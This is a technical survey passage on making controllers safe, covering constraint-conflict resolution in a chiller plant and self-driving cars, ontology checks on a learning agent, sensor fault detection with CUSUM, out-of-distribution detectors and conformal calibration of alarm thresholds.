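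Without the load requirement, the chillers can run at a lower output, so that rule goes back. Without its limit, chiller 1 could supply 500 kW, so the limit goes back too, and the same applies to chiller 2. Removing the 400 kW limit on chiller 3 changes nothing, because the maintenance rule holds that chiller at zero, so the limit stays out. Removing the maintenance rule lets chiller 3 run, so that rule goes back. The conflict therefore consists of the load requirement, the limits on chillers 1 and 2, and the ban on running a chiller under maintenance. This is also the smallest conflict, because no other combination of these rules is impossible.

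That is not always so. Suppose an electricity contract also caps total cooling at 850 kW in the afternoon. The cap and the load now form a two-rule conflict. The filter will find either this conflict or the four-rule one and then stop, depending on the order in which it removes rules. Finding the smallest conflict is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases (Fischetti, 2026, *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*). Fischetti also reports an earlier comparison in which the smallest conflict was more than two constraints shorter than a commercial solver's in only 7% of cases, and took about ten thousand times as long to compute. The quick answer is probably good enough for most control rooms. The smallest conflict may also not be the only one, and in this example lifting the cap would still leave the plant 100 kW short.

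The result also depends on which limits the software treats as removable. Fischetti counts the upper and lower bounds of variables as removable, while some other tools always keep them. A tool that keeps them would report only that the load conflicts with the maintenance rule, so the operator would not see that the capacity of the other chillers contributes to the conflict.

The solver can list the conflicting rules, but it cannot decide which one should give way. In this plant the choices are very different.

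| Rule | Result of relaxing it | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Supply 900 kW | 100 kW too little cooling, so some rooms get warmer | The facility manager |
| Chillers 1 and 2 supply at most 400 kW each | An overload of 100 kW in total | The manufacturer or a responsible engineer, in advance |
| A chiller under maintenance must not run | A machine starts while someone may be working on it | Nobody |

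The maintenance rule can stay the same even if the fact it depends on changes. For example, the technician may have finished an hour ago and forgotten to close the work order. The reasoner's derivation traces back to work order 17, so the operator knows whom to call. Only the technician should be able to close the order.

A person can make such choices when there is time. *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) describes a planning tool that shows users a conflict and lets them pick which constraint to relax. The tool then recomputes what still has to change, which would help with the second conflict in the chiller example.

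A car can't wait for an operator. *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rousseas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets the controller drop soft constraints while it runs and keep the hard ones. The method assumes that all the hard constraints can always be met together. That assumption would be false in the chiller example if the rooms held medicines and the load were a hard constraint too, and the plant would then need a fallback.

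Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, show why freezing is a poor answer to conflicting traffic rules. They cite news reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. In their method, engineers mark each rule as negotiable or non-negotiable. Each rule φ has a score ρ, which is negative when the car breaks it. The program then chooses commands and allowances δ that

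minimise Σ δ_φ, subject to ρ_φ ≥ −δ_φ for negotiable rules and ρ_φ ≥ 0 for the others.

This finds the smallest total violation, which need not be the least harmful. In the chiller example, supplying 100 kW too little and overloading a chiller by 100 kW would count equally if both rules were negotiable. Wu and Lyu note that several solutions can tie, so they add a second stage that compares the collision risk each road user faces. In one of their scenarios, an out-of-control vehicle approaches a stationary car from behind. The solution with the smallest violation moves the car only slightly into the emergency lane, while the second stage accelerates it further in, away from the likely collision.

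Labelling each rule as negotiable or non-negotiable matters as much as the optimisation. In another scenario, a pedestrian steps in front of the car while an ambulance approaches from behind. Apart from the vehicle's physical limits, the only non-negotiable rule is to stay within the drivable area. Keeping two metres from the pedestrian is negotiable. There may be good reasons for this, because braking hard could cause a collision with the ambulance. But it is a decision about whom to put at risk, and a programmer should not make it alone.

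Engineers can also rank the rules beforehand. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a rulebook for nuTonomy's self-driving cars that ranks rules from law, ethics and local culture by priority. The ranking may be partial, leaving some pairs of rules unordered. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains how a program can use a ranking to choose between two possible paths. The program finds the most important rule that each path breaks and prefers the path whose broken rule ranks lower. A basic rulebook can serve several countries, with rules and priorities added for each jurisdiction. People can review such a ranking before the car drives, which is hard to do with a compromise that a program computes in a fraction of a second.

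### An ontology that checks a learner's moves

Orhand and Ayadi (2025), in *Towards a neurosymbolic approach based on Anticipatory Learning Classifier Systems and Ontologies*, propose a closer connection between ontology and learner. Their learner builds up a collection of rules, each of which links a situation and an action to an expected effect. In a maze, one such rule might apply when there is a free path to the north and a wall to the east, and predict what the learner will see after it moves north. Before the learner carries out an action, it submits the action to the ontology, which returns one of four answers:

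- *valid*: the action is acceptable;
- *preferred*: the action is the best choice according to the ontology's rules;
- *rejected*: the action is forbidden or dangerous;
- *suggestion*: the action is not acceptable, but the answer includes an alternative.

Each answer also includes a reason that a person can read. In the example, the learner is in the first column and fourth row of a maze and tries to move north. The ontology lists the cell to the north as dangerous. The learner could not have discovered this danger, because it can observe nothing that distinguishes the cell and entering it brings no negative reward.

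1. It requests the learner's own rule for this position and action.
2. It uses the rule to work out which cell the move would lead to.
3. It checks that the cell is a path and is not dangerous. The cell to the north fails.
4. It requests the learner's other rules for the position and looks for one that leads to a safe and little-visited cell.
5. It returns *suggestion*, proposes a move north-east and gives the danger to the north as the reason.

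If the ontology finds no alternative, it can reject the action, and the learner has to propose another. Orhand and Ayadi recognise that the learner could get stuck if the ontology rejects every move. They also show that a decision can depend on whether a rule is a hard or soft constraint. If the learner picks a safe cell it has already visited often, the ontology can accept the move when exploration is a soft constraint but refuse it when exploration is a hard one.

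The paper's experiments test only the learner. Orhand and Ayadi removed a bias towards actions that cause visible changes and compared the learner with and without it in 23 mazes, running each version 30 times per maze. The version without the bias also learned to balance a pole on a moving cart in all 30 runs, which no learner of this type had managed before. The safeguard appears only in worked examples, and Orhand and Ayadi leave a working interface and its evaluation to future research. The paper therefore doesn't measure how many dangerous moves the safeguard would stop or how many safe ones it would refuse.

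Such a test should examine a weakness in the design. The safeguard relies on the learner's own prediction of the next cell, so it checks the wrong cell if the learner is wrong about where a move leads. In the maze experiments, a random action also had a 25% chance of replacing the chosen one, so the learner could end up in a different cell even when its prediction for the chosen action was correct. A stricter safeguard would check every cell that a move could lead to, as shields computed from a model of the surroundings can.

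### The trap in "not dangerous"

The safety check in the maze rests on the condition not(isDangerous(cell)), and its meaning depends on how the reasoner treats missing information.

OWL, the Web Ontology Language that Zaki used for the robot, follows open-world reasoning, which treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. If the ontology doesn't list a cell as dangerous, the reasoner can't infer from this that the cell is safe. Closed-world reasoning, which is usual in databases, treats a missing fact as false. A cell that isn't listed as dangerous then counts as not dangerous, and the learner may enter it.

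| Entry for the cell | Open-world reasoning | Closed-world reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Not safe | Not safe |
| Not dangerous | Safe | Safe |
| None | Unknown | Safe |

Orhand and Ayadi don't specify whether their rule uses closed-world or open-world reasoning. With closed-world reasoning, the safeguard protects the learner only from dangers that someone has entered in the ontology. With open-world reasoning, it approves a move only if the ontology contains or can derive the fact that the cell is not dangerous, and in a large or changing environment that fact may be unavailable for most cells.

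A hard constraint is usually better if it requires positive evidence of safety. For example, a rule could require that someone has inspected the cell recently enough, not just that nobody has reported a danger. The program can then treat "unknown" as a reason to slow down or call a person. This reduces availability somewhat, but it makes gaps in the ontology visible.

Closed-world reasoning makes sense when someone is responsible for keeping a list complete. If the plant's procedures forbid all work on a chiller without an open order, the absence of an order is good evidence that nobody is working on it, unless technicians sometimes hang a paper tag on the machine and enter the order later.

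Even if the reasoner handles missing facts correctly, the problem can reappear when its results are translated into constraints for the solver. The solver's model contains only the constraints that the translation program adds. If the reasoner can't establish whether chiller 3 is available and the program therefore adds nothing, the solver can use it. The translation program needs an explicit rule for "unknown", which in this plant should be to add q₃ = 0.

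### Time, upkeep and wrong facts

Reasoning can be slow. In Zaki's measurements, it took about 2 seconds for an ontology of 0.343 MB and 30 seconds for one of 4 MB. The ontology was also about 25 times as large as the raw data, so feeding in every sensor reading would quickly increase the reasoning time. A two-second delay is no problem for a cooling plant that receives a command every five minutes, but a car at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres in two seconds, and a controller that issues 20 commands a second has 50 milliseconds for each.

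One solution is to run the reasoner only when a relevant fact changes and reuse the resulting constraints in the faster checks on each command. The constraints can then be out of date for as long as the reasoner takes to run, so a change that could injure someone within seconds, such as a person opening a machine's guard, should stop the machine directly through an interlock.

Solvers need a time limit too. Lojović and Nikolić tested the solver Choco on 698 problems chosen for their difficulty. It solved 634 within the limit with its default settings and 654 with a learned order of propagation steps. The invented plant is trivial by comparison, but a plant with many machines and rules that span several hours may not be. A solver that runs out of time has not proved that the rules conflict. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models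 via Formal Abstractions* (2026) describes how CP-SAT, Google's constraint solver, can return the best solution it has found by the time limit or a proof that none exists. If it has neither, the controller should use its fallback, and nobody should relax rules because of the timeout.

Maintaining the ontology takes expert time. Zaki also collected data from Jackal while colleagues triggered faults such as a flat tyre or an interrupted laser scanner. Each five-minute run produced about 200 MB of data in 82 files, and the final analysis used three of them. A neural network learned to distinguish normal from abnormal runs, but an expert had to help interpret the results and turn them into rules. Zaki describes removing this human step as an open challenge. Human review of safety rules is worth keeping anyway, because a wrong rule affects every decision that depends on it.

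The most serious errors can arise before the reasoner starts, when a program turns sensor data into symbols. Zaki tried five learning methods on a standard set of 214 glass samples, as a stand-in for a robot that identifies materials. The best was right 67.76% of the time. If its answers were entered directly into an ontology, about one fact in three would be wrong, and the reasoner would draw conclusions from the wrong facts as if they were certain. A consistency check finds a wrong fact only if it contradicts another one. Storing a confidence and a time with each fact helps, as does entering "unknown" when the confidence is low or the reading is old.

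Symbols can also hide extreme values. For the pole-balancing task, Orhand and Ayadi divided the pole's speed of rotation into three equal ranges between −1 and 1 and assigned any value outside those limits to the nearest range. A value of 5 therefore received the same symbol as 0.5. That worked for learning to balance a pole, but a safety rule based on these symbols could never detect excessive speed. A separate symbol for values outside the expected range would make this possible.

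Two different situations can also produce the same symbols. The learner perceives only the eight cells around it, so some cells in the maze look identical to it. If one of two such cells is next to a hidden danger and the other isn't, the ontology can't give the right answer from a description of the surroundings alone. It also needs the learner's position, from a source that doesn't depend on what the learner sees.

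## Detecting abnormal sensor readings and unfamiliar inputs

A reasoner draws firm conclusions from any facts it receives, and a learned controller returns a command for any readings, so the system has to catch bad data before either uses it. Simple arithmetic can often reveal incorrect sensor readings. Readings may also be correct but come from a situation the controller never encountered in training, and a monitor usually has to learn from the training data to detect this.

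### Simple checks on each reading

In the first cooling plant's records, Luo and colleagues found missing values, physically impossible values, sudden jumps and sensors stuck at one value. They turned these faults into a checklist, which made the second building's records much quicker to review. Similar faults occurred during live operation. A program can test for most of them whenever a reading arrives.

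- Range: the reading must lie between two physical limits. Chilled water cannot flow at 20 °F unless it contains antifreeze.
- Rate of change: two successive readings may not differ by more than the fastest possible change. If a car's speed can change by at most 10 metres per second each second, two readings taken 0.05 seconds apart should differ by no more than 0.5 metres per second, plus some sensor noise.
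- Stuck value: real measurements usually flicker in the last digit, so a long run of identical readings suggests a dead sensor. How long is too long depends on the sensor. A thermometer that rounds to whole degrees can repeat itself for an hour and be fine.
- Age: the time since the measurement must stay below a limit. The time stamp should come from the sensor, because the program that receives the reading only knows when it arrived.

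Short gaps in the data need a rule too. In the cooling project, if a sensor delivered nothing in the current five-minute window, the program could use a reading from a set time earlier. This is reasonable for water temperature, which changes slowly, but the program should copy the reading's original time stamp as well as its value. With a new time stamp, the old reading would pass the age check no matter how long the sensor had not been working.

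Data errors that look plausible pass all of these checks. Luo and colleagues noticed some data faults only because they watched the controller closely, or because the building's system had already stopped accepting the controller's commands.

### Two sensors that should agree

A thermometer that reads half a degree too high passes every test above. To find the error, the program needs a second measurement of the same temperature, which the cooling plants happened to have. All the chillers feed into a common pipe with its own temperature sensor. When only one chiller runs, all the water in the pipe comes from it, so the chiller's outlet sensor and the pipe's sensor should show the same temperature.

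Luo and colleagues plotted one sensor against the other and found that their readings did not always match, because sensors had drifted out of calibration. In one plot, the readings jumped to a new position after someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. Even perfectly calibrated sensors can differ a little because they sit in slightly different places. A test should therefore compare the difference between two sensors' readings with its usual value rather than with zero.

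When two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is at fault. Comparing the shared pipe's sensor with each chiller's sensor while that chiller runs alone can help identify it. If the pipe's sensor differs from all of them by the same amount, it has probably drifted. If it differs from only one, that chiller's sensor is more likely at fault. When several chillers run, the pipe's temperature should equal the flow-weighted average of their outlet temperatures, so the comparison can continue as long as the flow meters are reliable.

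Repairing a sensor can also cause control errors. Luo and colleagues report that their controller had learned to compensate for some miscalibration. Once a technician corrects the sensor, that compensation introduces an error until the controller is retrained. A drift monitor will probably raise an alarm then too, and operators could trace it to the repair through the calibration work order.

### Adding up small deviations

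A small, steady error is hard to see in any one reading because noise hides it. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the deviations instead. Let *d* be the difference between the two temperature sensors, μ its usual average and σ its usual standard deviation. The program first converts each difference into standard deviations and then updates a running sum *S*:

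z_t = (d_t − μ)/σ,  S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).

The program raises an alarm when the sum *S* exceeds a limit *h*. It subtracts a small amount *k*, called the slack, each time it updates the sum. While the sensors behave normally, *z* averages zero, so subtracting the slack keeps returning *S* to zero. A second sum with the signs reversed detects errors in the other direction.

Suppose the difference averages 0.1 °F, with a standard deviation of 0.2 °F, until one sensor slips and the average rises to 0.3 °F, an offset of one standard deviation. With a slack of 0.5 and a limit of 5, and ignoring noise, each reading adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the sum. The sum equals the limit at the tenth reading and exceeds it at the eleventh, when it reaches 5.5 and raises the alarm. At one reading every five minutes, that takes 55 minutes.

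The obvious alternative is to raise an alarm whenever a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means above 0.7 °F. With the new average at 0.3 °F, noise pushes only about 2.3% of readings above that threshold. The test therefore has a 22% chance of detecting the fault over eleven readings.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before an alarm, with noise included:

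| Offset in standard deviations | Single readings, limit 3 | Cumulative sum, slack 0.5, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The cumulative sum detects small offsets much faster than the test on single readings and has fewer false alarms. The single-reading test is slightly faster for large offsets, so it makes sense to run both.

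The best slack is half the offset that the engineer wants to detect, according to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*. Among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, this choice finds that offset soonest on average. The reason lies in how much evidence a reading provides. If the noise follows a bell curve, the logarithm of how much likelier a reading *z* is with an offset δ than without one is

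δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2).

Apart from the constant factor δ, this is exactly what the program adds to the sum when *k* = δ/2.

After a repair, the program can start the sum at half the limit instead of at zero, in case the repair did not work. This cuts the average time to detect an offset of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, but false alarms come every 430 readings instead of every 465.

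All these figures assume that successive readings are independent. Temperatures taken five minutes apart usually aren't, because a disturbance in the pipe can last for several readings, so false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows. Even one false alarm in 465 readings is one every 39 hours for a single pair of sensors, and many plants would need a higher limit.

### How learned detectors score an input

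A camera image has no second sensor reading to compare it with, and range checks on individual pixels help little because a pixel can have almost any value. Detectors for such inputs calculate a score that should be low for data like the training data and high for other data. Some calculate it from the input alone, while others use the model's internal values or outputs.

| Detector | What it reads | Score |
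|---|---|---|
| Image-property quantiles | Input | Whether brightness, saturation, entropy or the amount of edges is outside its usual range |
| Autoencoder | Input | Squared error after compressing and rebuilding the input |
| Mahalanobis distance | Input or internal values | (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) |
| Nearest neighbour | Input or internal values | Distance to the closest training examples |
| Box abstraction | Internal values | Whether the values are outside every box drawn around those of correct answers |
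| Softmax | Outputs | 1 minus the highest class probability |
| Energy | Outputs | −log Σ exp(output of each class) |
| Ensemble disagreement | Outputs of several models | Average squared distance of the predictions from their mean |

Dario and colleagues used a version of the image-property check that learns how brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges vary across the training images. It rejects an image if any of the four falls among the most extreme values, for instance the outer 1%. The check is fast, and the operator can see what is wrong with a rejected image, such as too much brightness. It misses unfamiliar content and unusual combinations of properties. For example, a very dark image with a lot of edges may be unlike any training image even if each property is common on its own.

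Mahalanobis distance can detect unusual combinations of readings. It measures how far an input *x* is from the training average μ, using a matrix Σ that describes how much the variables vary and how they vary together. Suppose the two temperature sensors from the earlier example each vary over the day with a standard deviation of 1 °F, and their correlation is 0.95. If both are 1.5 °F above average, the squared distance is 2.3. If one is 1.5 °F above and the other 1.5 °F below, it is 90, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

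This method assumes that the training data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud, and it can fail when they don't. Some chiller plants have two operating modes, one with the compressors running and one that cools the water without them in cold weather. Their data would probably form two clouds, with the average between them, possibly at a combination of readings that never occurs in practice. That combination would still score zero, the most normal score possible.

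A nearest-neighbour detector can handle training data that form two separate clusters, because it only looks for training examples close to the new input. But in data with many dimensions, even familiar inputs can be far from every stored example. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) provides some evidence for this by comparing fifteen detectors on six simulated control tasks. Kernel density estimation, which also judges an input by the training examples around it, did better than Mahalanobis distance on the two tasks with six and eight state variables, but worse on the four tasks with 17 or more.

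An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Because it learns only from training data, it should reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar input. However, a flexible autoencoder may reconstruct these inputs well, and a foggy image can produce a small error because it contains little detail. Small objects can also add too little to the total error to be detected. For example, a child who takes up 20 by 40 pixels covers about 0.25% of a 640 by 480 image.

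To build a box-abstraction monitor, engineers run the finished model on its training images and record its internal values whenever its answer is correct. They sort these values into groups and store the lowest and highest value of each variable in each group, which defines a box. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the current values fall outside all the boxes. The comparison is fast and does not require retraining the model. However, a box also accepts combinations of values that never appeared in the data, such as one high value with one low value when the two always rose and fell together. Bad inputs can also disturb the internal values without pushing them out of the boxes. With the heaviest noise on Dario and colleagues' runway images, such a monitor caught only 6% of the model's errors, while the image-property check caught all of them.

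Softmax converts a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the outputs, so raw outputs of 12, 8 and 8 give the top class a probability of 96%, and so do outputs of 5, 1 and 1. The energy score also depends on the overall size of the outputs. It is about −12 for the first set and −5 for the second, so it can flag an input that activates every class only weakly. Neither score helps if an unfamiliar input produces one large output. Both also require classes, so they can monitor a sign detector but not a controller whose output is a steering angle.

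Ensemble disagreement is usually low where the networks had plenty of training data and high where they had little. It doesn't reveal an error when all the networks make the same mistake, as they did in the cooling project.

### Why controllers need more than image checks

Most research on these detectors used image classifiers, which receive a series of unrelated pictures. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) emphasise in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a controller's inputs depend on its own earlier commands. Twenty frames of the same strange shadow in one second are therefore hardly stronger evidence than one frame. But the order of the frames contains information that a single image lacks, because a car that was 40 metres from an obstacle cannot be 60 metres from it a moment later.

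A detector also learns what is normal from recordings of one policy. After retraining, the new policy may take the machine through states that the old policy avoided, and the detector may raise alarms when nothing is wrong. Engineers should refit the detector, or at least retest it, whenever they change the policy. A plant that retrains its models every day has to automate this step.

The physics can also change while every image stays normal, as on black ice. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changed physics from states the controller rarely encountered in training. Measures of a model's uncertainty can find these rare states but not changed physics. Earlier detectors that compared transitions (steps from one state to the next) detected changed physics but missed rare states.

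### Comparing the prediction with what happened

To detect changed physics, a monitor can predict the next state from the current state and the command, and then measure the error:

e_{t+1} = x_{t+1} − f̂(x_t, u_t),

where *f̂* is a model of the machine, either learned or written by an engineer.

A car that decelerates at 6 m/s² under full braking and receives 20 commands a second should slow by 0.3 m/s between commands. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, it slows by only 0.15 m/s, so the prediction is off by 0.15 m/s. If the prediction error normally has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, this is an offset of 1.5 standard deviations. A cumulative sum with a slack of 0.5 then grows by 1.0 with each reading and passes its limit of 5 at the sixth, after 0.3 seconds and about six metres of travel.

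This method only works if the changed property affects the response to the command. On a road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the car still responds normally to gentle braking at 1 m/s², so the monitor cannot detect the change until the first hard stop. If the obstacle is 50 metres away by then, the alarm comes too late, because the car needs 67 metres to stop. The alarm can still help with the next obstacle if the car slows down and keeps a larger distance from then on.

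Real transitions are partly random, so a good detector should tolerate ordinary randomness. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) uses several networks that each generate multiple possible next states. Its score is the distance from the actual next state to the nearest predicted one, so a gust of wind raises no alarm if at least one prediction is close to the resulting state.

Prashant and colleagues train an autoencoder to reconstruct the next state, given the current one, and compare its error with errors from the training environment. Their method improved detection by up to 17% over earlier methods. They also describe it as guaranteeing detection at a chosen confidence level, a claim that needs some care. If the sample is representative, engineers can use errors on familiar transitions to estimate how often such transitions will cause false alarms, but the share of changed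 transitions that the detector catches also depends on how large the change is.

The method that Mittag and colleagues recommend at the end of their comparison is simpler.

1. Train one small network on normal operation to predict the change in state from the state and the command.
2. Calculate how unlikely the actual change is, given the network's usual errors.
3. Subtract the average of this value at the same point in normal runs, divide by its standard deviation there, and ignore the sign.
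4. Average the last 20 results.

They had set out to test a more elaborate detector, which compared the first network's predictions with those of a second network that predicted each step backwards in time. This combination came first among the fifteen detectors, but without the backward network the ranking was about as good and alarms came two steps earlier. The gains seem to come from including the command, correcting for the point in the run, and averaging.

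### Results on simulated machines

The comparison covered a lunar lander, a two-link arm called Acrobot, three walking or running robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout, with ten separately trained policies for each. The experimenters introduced a fault a third of the way into a run, then measured how well each detector ranked faulty steps above normal ones. As before, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

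Two of the faults left individual readings looking normal. One enlarged every change in Acrobot's state by a constant factor, as if its mass or friction had changed. The other delayed the lander's readings by up to ten steps.

| Detector | Acrobot, changed physics | Lander, delayed readings |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the state | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder on the state | 0.54 | 0.51 |
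| Ensemble disagreement | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Prediction error of one network | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Prediction error of an ensemble (PEDM) | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Forward and backward prediction | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| The same without the command | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The detectors that examine one state at a time perform close to chance on both faults. Ensemble disagreement does little better on Acrobot. Its networks also predict the next state from the current state and the command, but the method never compares their predictions with what happened. If the state and the command are familiar, the networks can all agree on a prediction that is wrong because the physics has changed.

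Delayed readings are hard to detect without the commands, because they still form a valid sequence of states that just no longer matches the commands. The detector that ignores commands drops to 0.52, and even the best detector reaches only 0.73. An age check would catch this fault with a single subtraction, if the sensor attaches an accurate time stamp.

These results do not hold in every environment. With changed physics in Breakout, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.84 and PEDM only 0.73, probably because the experimenters altered the observations rather than the game, which made the frames look abnormal. On the lander, no detector scored much above 0.8 for changed physics. When a fault in Acrobot affected only one command, all fifteen detectors scored 0.65 or less. Ice that is noticeable only under hard braking is difficult to detect for the same reason.

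To rank the detectors more broadly, Mittag and colleagues used the four faults they could test on all six machines: noisy sensors, sensor dropouts, a sudden shift in the readings, and an actuator that sticks. Forward and backward prediction averaged 0.96, PEDM 0.92 and Mahalanobis distance 0.83. Including the command added only 0.01, probably because the state nearly always determines which command these policies give. The best detector still raised many false alarms, flagging 13% of normal steps when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of faulty ones.

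The cumulative-sum test did poorly, with an average of 0.74 and a delay of 183 steps before the alarm. The experimenters applied it directly to the machine's state, but the position of a walking robot's leg has no steady normal value to measure deviations from. The test suits quantities that should stay constant, such as the difference between two sensors or the error of a prediction.

Averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using single scores raised the ranking score from 0.93 to 0.97 for faults of medium severity, but the alarm came after 6.2 steps instead of 2.2. A car that receives 20 commands a second and travels at 20 metres per second would go four metres further before the alarm.

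Many older results on controllers are probably too optimistic, because a detector's score can rise during a run even when nothing is wrong. A test that compares the steps before a fault with the steps after it counts this rise as a detection. When Mittag and colleagues pretended that a fault had occurred in runs without one, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find it. In their earlier study, one detector scored 0.90 by the usual method but 0.54 when they compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal run.

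Step 3 of the recommended method corrects for this rise, but it requires runs with a common starting point, which a cooling plant that never stops doesn't have. Engineers would have to group normal data in another way, perhaps by time of day, load and operating mode, and the comparison doesn't show how well that works. All six machines were also simulated, with faults that began at a fixed moment, whereas a real sensor or bearing often gets worse over months.

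Few of these methods are too slow for the car, which receives a command every 50 milliseconds. PEDM needed about 0.2 milliseconds per step, and the forward and backward prediction needed less than 0.002. One detector that calculates many statistics for each variable took between 4 and 117 milliseconds, depending on the machine. Much simpler statistics may be enough. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector that uses only the average over a run and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. On standard tests, it was about five percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives and needed about 600 times less computation. An average over a whole run would come too late to stop a car, so the car's monitor would have to calculate it over a short, moving window.

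## Setting alarm thresholds and combining monitors

A monitor raises an alarm only when its detector's score passes a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the monitor raises many false alarms, and if it is too high, the monitor misses faults. A monitor in a control loop repeats its test many times a second, so even a very small error rate produces many errors over time.

### False alarms per hour

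Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of normal inputs. At 10 steps a second, it runs 36,000 tests an hour and raises about 360 false alarms, or one every ten seconds. In a cooling plant that receives a command every five minutes, the same monitor would raise only about three a day. To average no more than one false alarm per 1,000 hours at 10 steps a second, it could wrongly reject at most one normal input in 36 million.

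Abnormal inputs are also rare, so most alarms can be false even if the detector is good. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is abnormal, and the monitor detects 95% of abnormal inputs and wrongly rejects 1% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are abnormal and 95 of them raise an alarm. The other 99,900 are normal and raise 999 alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are true. In general,

share of true alarms = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f),

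where *p* is the share of abnormal inputs, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Perfect detection would barely change the result, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make almost half the alarms true. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how useful such software can be.

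Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a detector's false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, since nobody can test a requirement for "a robust detector". For a controller, the requirement should also specify whether the false-positive rate is per step, per hour or per drive.

### Conformal calibration

Learned detectors' scores vary in distribution, so a rule such as "three standard deviations above the average" can give a false-alarm rate very different from the textbook value. Conformal calibration sets the threshold without assuming a distribution shape. The following example uses 99 calibration scores and a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

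1. Run the finished detector on 99 normal inputs that played no part in its training, and record the scores.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, where *n* is the number of scores, α the target rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the 95th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds it.

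If a new input is normal in the same way as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5%.

The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few scores. With 20 scores, a plain 95% cut-off is the 19th smallest, and a new normal score has a 2 in 21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding it. The formula gives the 20th smallest instead, which lowers the chance to 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, uses the plain cut-off and therefore treats its stated level as approximate. A target of 1% needs at least 99 scores and a target of 0.1% at least 999, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores.

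The bound on false alarms holds if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. Independent inputs from an unchanging source meet this condition, but 99 consecutive frames from one drive do not, because they are nearly identical and provide little information about the next tunnel. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a detector for a two-armed robot, also lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour as reasons the guarantee may not strictly hold in use.

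Even with exchangeable scores, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the distribution of the actual rate for a single set. With 99 scores and a 5% target, the rate is between about 2% and 9% in nine sets out of ten, and above 5% in 44% of them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an average guarantee may not satisfy a company that will rely on one data set for years. Using the 98th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 95th would reduce the chance of a rate above 5% to about 4%, but the monitor would miss more faults. Collecting more data avoids this trade-off. With 1,000 scores and a 10% target, the actual rate is typically between 8% and 12%.

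Conformal calibration bounds the false alarm rate but does not guarantee that the monitor detects faults. A detector that outputs random numbers could be calibrated to raise alarms on 5% of normal inputs, but it would also raise alarms on only 5% of faults. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, makes the same point about a detector for robot failures. Its calibration bounds false alarms on successful runs but does not guarantee that the detector catches failures or that the response to an alarm is safe.

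Engineers can bound the share of missed failures by calibrating on failures instead. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) used 50 simulated flights that ended unsafely to calibrate a warning that should reach the pilot 0.25 seconds before the failure. In tests on 500 flights, the share of missed failures stayed below the chosen limit. This approach needs recorded or simulated failures that resemble future ones, and it doesn't bound the false-alarm rate. Engineers have to run separate tests to measure whichever error the calibration doesn't cover.

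### Calibrating over whole episodes

To bound how many drives a false alarm will interrupt, engineers treat each whole episode as one example, since a bound for each step is of little use here. They record 99 successful episodes, take the highest score from each and use the 95th smallest of these maxima as the threshold. A new successful episode then has at most a 5% chance of containing any false alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) derives this guarantee for robots whose conditions have not changed since calibration.

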